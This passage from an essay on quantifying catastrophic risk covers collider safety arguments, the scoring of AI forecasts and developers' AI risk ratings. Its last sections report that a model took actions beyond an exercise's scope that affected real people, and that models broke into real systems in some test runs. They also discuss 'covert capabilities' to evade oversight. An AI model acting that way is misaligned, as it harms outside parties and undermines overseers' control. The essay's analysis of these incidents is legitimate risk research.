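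0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the analysis had been flawed. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would not help much. It would set P(X|A) to zero, but the second term would still be one in a million.

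### Failures of theory, model and calculation

An analysis is sound if its theory is adequate for the purpose (T), its model applies that theory properly to the case (M), and its calculations are correct (C). Ord and colleagues therefore write

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If each part has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the whole analysis has a chance of about three in 1,000.

The paper's example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats its interior. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, understood the theory but used too narrow a model. They left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Fallout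 killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, because Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. The paper misnames the spacecraft the "Observer".

Analysts who consider only model uncertainty and uncertain input values have no category for unit errors or gaps in the background theory. By contrast, reactor analysts' omission of some accident causes from WASH-1400 would count as a model failure.

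### How often scientific arguments are flawed

To estimate P(not A), the chance that the analysis is wrong, Ord and colleagues start with how often journals retract papers. About 0.006% of biomedical papers had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this estimate as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted.

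The leading journals' retraction rates are slightly below that range. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* found that *Science* and *PNAS* had each retracted about 0.09% of the papers they had published since 1980. *The Retraction Penalty* gives a rate of 0.91% for *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, but this should probably read 0.091%. The paper describes the rate as 9.6 times the background rate, and its highest rate for a whole field is 0.014%, which multiplied by 9.6 is only 0.13%.

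Many retractions also have causes other than error. The study that Ord and colleagues relied on attributed 62% of 395 retractions to unintentional error. A later study of 2,047 retractions, quoted in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, attributed only 21% to error and 67% to misconduct. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* lists several other studies that found mostly misconduct. If 21% is right, the leading journals retract about one paper in 5,000 because of error. The rate for physics may also differ, since biomedical papers are retracted about twice as often as those in other natural sciences.

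Direct searches for errors give far higher figures. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published papers about AI and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. But such counts depend heavily on the checker. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three language models about published articles. All three reported "clear errors" in most of them, and the number depended much more on the model than on the journal.

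Ord and colleagues base their estimate of the rate of calculation errors on hospitals, where staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. They assume that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and put the rate at one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

None of these rates measures the chance that a safety analysis has a flaw serious enough to matter. Both factors in the second term also depend on what counts as a flaw. If every misprint counts, P(not A) is close to one, but P(X|not A) is tiny because most misprints make no difference. If only mistakes that would overturn the conclusion count, P(not A) is much smaller and P(X|not A) much larger. An analyst who combines a high P(not A) from a broad definition with a high P(X|not A) from a narrow one will overestimate the total.

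### Errors in collider safety reports

Safety reports for particle colliders provide more relevant evidence. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, physicists considered whether the collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth's atomic nuclei into more of itself. The laboratory's review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, judged that theory alone ruled out the danger. It added that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

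*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes a possible gap in the comparison with cosmic rays. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up, but one made in a head-on collision at RHIC might be slow enough to survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore looked at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would have ended up in new stars and made them explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often strangelets can form. From this they calculated an upper limit on the risk of two in a billion per year and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

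That conclusion does not follow. At the upper limit, the expected number of catastrophes in a run of 500 million years is one, which gives a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) criticised this statement and another by the Brookhaven reviewers, that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the phrase. Kent also misstated one of the reviewers' limits by a factor of two, and corrected the error in 2015.

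Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is 0.3%, which is more than a million times the yearly risk the argument is meant to rule out.

After RHIC had run for five years, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified another gap in the original argument. The Earth's survival might be little evidence about the risk, because of the effect later known as the anthropic shadow. The paper used the Earth's fairly late formation to derive a new upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that this derivation contained a "fundamental error". If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time does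 not depend on when it formed, so its formation date is no evidence about the rate. Those who reject the anthropic shadow would say that the original argument did not have this gap.

Physicists found mistakes or disputed steps in several of these arguments, which suggests that P(not A) is well above one in a million. But nobody found that the danger was real, which is some evidence that P(X|not A) is low.

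### When several arguments are better than one

The argument that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would not create a dangerous black hole changed even more often. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, recounts that in 1999 physicists called a collider powerful enough to make a black hole "a pipe dream". Two years later, theorists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make one every second. CERN's 2003 safety study concluded that these black holes would evaporate almost at once by emitting radiation Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote that its existence "remains an open question". Unruh later said physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

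Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. The black holes would usually start with an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and the planet's survival shows that they are harmless. Only neutral ones could have passed through. If space has many extra dimensions, these would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it has few, they could grow faster, but cosmic rays would also have created them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. The trapped black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

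A catastrophe would require the arguments from evaporation, charge and the survival of dense stars all to fail. If each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But if one failure in ten had a cause that made all three fail, that chance would be about one in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to common cause failures in reactors.

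One connection between the safety arguments strengthens the overall case. According to CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), black holes would lose their charge through a process based on principles very similar to those behind Hawking's radiation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about this process too, so the black holes would keep their charge and the argument from charge would hold. Other connections weaken the case, because the arguments from charge and from dense stars both depend on cosmic rays producing black holes at roughly the expected rate.

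For strangelets, Kent warns that the theoretical arguments and the astronomical limits "are not independent", because physicists need theory to derive the limits. Still, when arguments rest on different assumptions, one can hold where another fails. The argument from exploding stars avoids the assumption about how fast strangelets move that the argument from the Moon requires, but Ellis and colleagues note that it assumes strangelets last long enough to end up in a star.

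Running the LHC would not have tested the black hole argument, because in the worst case that Giddings and Mangano considered before turning to dense stars, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. A more powerful collider also needs a new analysis. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, and included ways of producing black holes in space that earlier researchers had not considered.

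### Objections to the correction

The hardest number to defend is P(X|not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed. In the opening example, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total risk from one in a million to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea of its value for the LHC, so they calculate how low it would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the second term must be below 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, P(X|not A) would still have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a value that low without an argument, and wanted further analysis before the LHC started.

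*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that CERN's Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a 2008 conference in Oxford. A correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* gives Ord's estimate as between one in 10,000 and one in a million. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the safety analysis, Ord's range implies that the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), is between 0.1% and 10%. Ten percent seems much too high, because Ellis and colleagues knew of no consistent theory in which black holes would be both stable and neutral. Mangano's figure is no easier to defend, because it leaves almost no room for a mistake in the analysis.

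Mangano also objected that he could apply a one in 1,000 chance of error "to everything". Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel. This answer is reasonable, but it relies entirely on judging which dangers are plausible, and the formula cannot do that. The formula also does not make every tiny probability suspect. Lottery organisers can rely on odds of less than one in a million because the calculation is simple and the draws keep testing it.

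A related worry, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block an action by imagining a terrible enough result. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

Errors can also make a risk estimate too high. For most estimates, such as WASH-1400's core-melt probability, doubt about the analysis is therefore no reason to raise the figure rather than lower it. But doubt should raise an estimate of one in a billion, which is so close to zero that nearly any other plausible value would be higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. When doubt raises an estimate, the true physical risk may still be zero, as Kent stresses about the collider limits, but people should be less confident that it is.

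Ord and colleagues' own argument may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and the reported probability of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall probability is then still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### A floor and a wider range

A widening factor stretches a range around the best guess, while the flawed-analysis formula adds an amount that does not depend on the reported figure. The table compares the two. The middle column starts with a 95% range that extends a factor of ten either way and widens it to a factor of 90, using the rule for physical measurements. The last column uses a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed and a one in 1,000 risk if it is.

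| Reported risk | Widened range | Total from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 90 million to 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 90 billion to 1 in 11 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 90 trillion to 1 in 11 billion | 1 in a million |
| Zero | zero | 1 in a million |

The total never falls below one in a million, however small the reported risk. This floor is only as reliable as the two guesses behind it, and a more thorough analysis can lower it by making a flaw less likely. The widened range has no floor, so it falls with the reported figure, and its lower end is even further from one in a million than the original range's. Widening also cannot correct an estimate of zero, such as the one Japan's hazard maps gave for a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku.

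Analysts who use both corrections may count the same mistakes twice, because the widening factors are based on past mistakes, which already include wrong theories and calculation errors.

For larger estimates, the formula changes the result substantially only if a flaw is fairly likely, and the change can go either way. Suppose the reported risk is 10% and there is an even chance that the analysis is flawed. The total risk falls to 6% if the risk given a flaw is 2%, and rises to 20% if the risk given a flaw is 30%.

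## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check estimates of its probability against a record. But forecasters have given probabilities for events such as AI passing a test or winning a competition, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to score. Most of the scored forecasts since 2021 gave fast progress too low a probability. Many older ones, and several by heads of AI companies, overestimated the pace.

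### A contest on benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests) by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Because the forecasters gave probability distributions, Steinhardt could evaluate their ranges as well as their best guesses. The table shows the first year's results, from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

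| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% | no |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher | yes |
| Recognising images altered to cause errors | 70.4% | somewhat lower | yes |

If the errors were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four 90% ranges about 5% of the time. The errors probably weren't independent, since both misses came from faster progress in language models than the forecasters expected.

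Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit caused his miss on MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt also paid a second group, Samotsvety, whose software had no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance to a score above 50.3%, which AI reached four years early.

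Timing also affected the result, because researchers published the record MATH score on the last day that counted. If they had published it a day later, it would have counted towards 2023 and the forecasters would have looked much better.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on another platform, Metaculus, did about as well. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result but again missed the MMLU result, although its forecasters had an extra month of information. Two questions are too few to show that anyone is calibrated, but it was evidently possible to foresee the second year's progress.

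### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger test from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and asked them about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The participants worked through four stages of discussion. FRI designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's accuracy.

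The median expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the results. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed this eightfold gap.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results, as reported in FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

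| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its 2024 score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its 2024 score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its 2024 score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplied together, the four ratios imply that the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. This would be strong evidence for the experts' probabilities if the results were independent, but progress in language models drove all four. The experts' real advantage may therefore be closer to that of a single question, a factor of two to four.

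The superforecasters also set the top of an early range too low. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, but AI had reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt suggests that some didn't have time to account for the 50.3% result, which appeared close to the first-stage deadline. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of green technology, so they did not simply underestimate new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many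 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

FRI then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run risk estimates and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate. But the comparison can't rule out that forecasting skill matters for long-run risk, because only a few of the short-run questions concerned AI and many had easy answers. Calibration questions in expert panels are likewise a good guide only when they resemble the questions of interest.

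### The expert panel and other recent forecasts

FRI now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

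The panel's 60% counts as a fairly good forecast of whether this would happen by 2040, but it doesn't show how early the experts expected it. Assuming a constant yearly rate, it implies about a 6% chance of a solution within the first year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, which on the same assumption implies roughly a 4% chance by September 2026. Neither group gave a range for the date, but the event would have fallen close to the lower end of a 90% range calculated this way from either forecast.

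About half of the variance in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half comes from disagreement between experts. Even if every expert reports their own uncertainty honestly, a typical individual range would have to be about 1.4 times (√2) as wide to reflect both sources.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

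| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
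| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

By Todd's count, the outcomes of three of his five forecasts fell within his ranges, and in the other two AI progressed much faster than he expected. If these were 90% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time. The count is provisional because some of the forecast dates had not yet arrived. Todd and most other forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and he thinks this was correct.

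The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years (FRI, *How well can large language models predict the future*). In July 2026 FRI concluded that AI had probably already caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's own test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cowen's forecast was much closer, though neither man had attached a probability to his range.

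### How wording changes the answers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and randomly assigned them different versions of some questions. One version asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another version asked the same about every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

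Answers to questions about catastrophe were inconsistent in a similar way. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways it could happen. National security officials made the same sort of error when their probabilities for opposite statements added up to more than 100%.

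Analysts add further uncertainty when they process the answers. Each researcher gave three combinations of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts must choose what curve to fit to those three points and how to combine the curves. A range based on one wording and one kind of curve therefore omits uncertainty that the survey revealed.

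The forecast dates have also moved both later and earlier. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the combined forecast of a group of researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2062. When the same researchers were surveyed again in 2019, that date moved to 2076. The larger survey in 2023 gave 2047.

### Revised timelines and missed ranges

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. The group has revised its forecasts several times since.

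| Date | Forecast or revision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for human-level AI, with median dates somewhat later |
| December 2025 | a new model puts full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

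The December revision comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and the April one from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A revised forecast counts as a missed range only if the new value lies outside the old range. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. A good part of that 50% would normally fall on 2027, so moving the likely date to 2027 keeps it inside the earlier range. The group's ranges have also been very wide. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% range for when superintelligence would arrive ran from 2027 to 2195.

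Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). This would be an ordinary update if its earlier 90% range had been 2027 to 2045, but if the range had been 2030 to 2033, Sentinel would in effect be admitting that it was too narrow. Even then, Sentinel would have replaced one forecast with another, and neither could be scored until the AI arrived or the dates passed.

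Repeated revisions can still be evidence of overprecision. For a forecaster with consistent beliefs,

variance of the first forecast = average variance left after revising + variance of the revised best guesses

Revisions to a forecast should vary no more than the first forecast's stated uncertainty allowed. If someone states a standard deviation of two years, a four-year change in the best guess should be rare, and several such changes would suggest that the stated uncertainty was too small. The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts by a few years, which is small compared with its uncertainty ranges.

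The group's model did miss on one quantity, how much AI speeds up AI progress. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large below 4%, so it was above the top of every version's 90% range. In August the group had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better modelling and evidence made them "somewhat more confident".

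However, the 1.7 is an estimate, and METR's staff said they would not be surprised if progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as in the past. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution could be from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold (1.3^0.8 to 3^0.8). At the lower end, the model's forecast might not have missed. The estimate is no more precise than the forecast it is being used to test.

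### Forecasts that overestimated AI

Early AI researchers expected far too much. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned collection, includes a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. The archive also attributes to Marvin Minsky a 1970 prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". No machine had reached that level by 1978, when the range ended.

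More recent predictions have failed as well. Another website, AI Forecast Ledger (2026), grades prominent public forecasts and counts one success among the five it has settled. The failures include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

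These lists are a poor basis for a correction. The archive lists predictions that failed or are still open but leaves out those that came true, and the ledger is a selection of the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. FRI's questions are better evidence because the organisers chose them before knowing the answers. Their weakness is that benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current AI does badly, and scores on such tests have mostly gone up.

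*AI 2027* is a more useful case because its forecasters made many numerical predictions and then graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. AI's contribution to speeding up research was only about 17% of what they had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues put that contribution five months ahead of the scenario, reversing the earlier assessment within a year. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

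Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. One sign would have been AI that succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take people eight hours. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this had not happened. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before, but there had been no very large jump.

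Far fewer forecasts of AI harm have been scored than forecasts of AI capability. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared, but isolated cases like this cannot show whether people generally overestimate the harm from AI.

### What can be scored

Forecasters can score predictions about test results, revenue and dates once the forecast date has passed. The AI Futures Project's members now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and we will know whether it is in a little over a year. Forecasters can also score predictions about incidents, such as the number of break-ins by AI systems in a year, if the question specifies what counts as an incident and who counts them.

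Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely, and outcomes can hardly test those for extinction. FRI's panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, while FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival would provide little evidence either. The tournament experts' estimate implies a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters' implies 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

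FRI has also begun publishing catastrophe probabilities from a group of AI models. The models' accuracy on questions that resolve within months is no better a guide to how reliable those probabilities are than the superforecasters' accuracy was for theirs.

Part of a risk estimate can be scored, however, because it depends on when very capable AI arrives as well as on what happens afterwards. If less capable systems pose no such risk, then

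P(catastrophe by a date) = P(very capable AI by then) × P(catastrophe by then, given such AI)

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 20% chance that AI reaches some capability and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 2%, with a range of 1% to 4%. If rapid progress raises the first estimate to 80%, the total becomes 8%, which is outside the range. The forecaster's record on capabilities would help show whether 20% was too low, but would provide no direct evidence about the 10%.

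## Adjusting AI risk ranges before comparing them with limits

AI developers decide whether to release a model long before anyone can check estimates of the harm it might do against what happens. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting in ways its developer would find unacceptable, as "low". That rating is not a numerical range, so it can't be widened to correct for overconfidence. Whether the older record can be applied to AI therefore depends on the form of the estimates and on whether AI assessors make the same mistakes as earlier risk assessors.

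### How developers and experts state the risk

Anthropic (2025) called the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, "very low, but not completely negligible". In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its document on Mythos 5, which had rated the risk "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text. In August the company raised the rating to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that these words have no strict definition and was inclined to call the August risk "medium". Without numbers, nobody can tell how far apart these ratings are.

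The August rating rests on a calculation in words. Anthropic breaks the risk into parts:

expected harm = P(misalignment occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes severe, undetected misalignment across much of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 and another one in 1,000, their overall risk estimates will differ by a factor of 50.

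Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives the model a score of 162.0 on an index of many benchmarks, with a 95% range of 158.2 to 169.0. The company recalculated the index 100 times, each time from a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range from the spread of the results. This method probably makes the range too narrow. For a simple average, results from random 80% subsets vary half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would, so an analyst would have to double the range's width. The index is more complicated than an average, so the right factor may differ.

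Estimates of misuse rely heavily on expert judgment. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. To assess Mythos 5.2, it had expert teams use the model on scientific problems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with another recent model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

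These figures measure how much a model helps, not the probability of an attack. To estimate that probability, analysts could ask experts how many groups try each year, what share of them reach the step where AI is useful, and how much AI then adds to their chance of success. If each answer is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 1,000 if the experts err in the same direction on all three.

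The research group MIT FutureTech asked experts about 24 AI risks. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that governments and companies continue their existing practices. The group's chart shows the average for each level. An average of ten points for catastrophic harm could mean that every expert gave it ten, or that one in ten gave it 100 and the rest gave it none.

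### The case for applying the older record

The conditions that made earlier ranges too narrow, such as small samples, are also present in AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 90% range for the rate of such actions in this one exercise is about 13% to 33%. None of the runs caused a catastrophe, but by the rule surgeons use for complications they have never had, 43 runs exclude only a risk above 7% per run.

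Assessors also miss causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company also missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. After discovering the gap, it retroactively changed its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

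Several of Anthropic's safety arguments can fail together, as supposedly independent safeguards did in reactors. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade its oversight methods. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Institutional pressure is harder to assess. Developers rate their own products while competing with one another, and the August report contained revised thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. NASA similarly stopped counting cracked turbine blades as engine failures. But Anthropic allowed for uncertainty in August, which NASA's managers did not do before Challenger. It raised its misalignment rating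 because the hacking incidents had made it less certain, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

AI catastrophe is unprecedented, as a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku seemed to be before 2011. Geologists could have corrected their estimates using earthquakes on similar faults and sand deposits left by earlier tsunamis, but AI assessors have no past catastrophes to count.

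### The case against

Reactor analysts could look up how often pumps and valves fail, and shuttle engineers had data from thousands of earlier rocket launches. AI developers now have failure data too, but the rates depend heavily on the situation. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while the British exercise produced unsanctioned actions in about one run in five, nearly 10,000 times as often. The two counts are compatible because they cover different tasks and different kinds of misbehaviour. Reactor analysts used failure rates for valves from chemical plants, but these counts show that an analyst cannot take a model's failure rate from one setting and use it in another in the same way.

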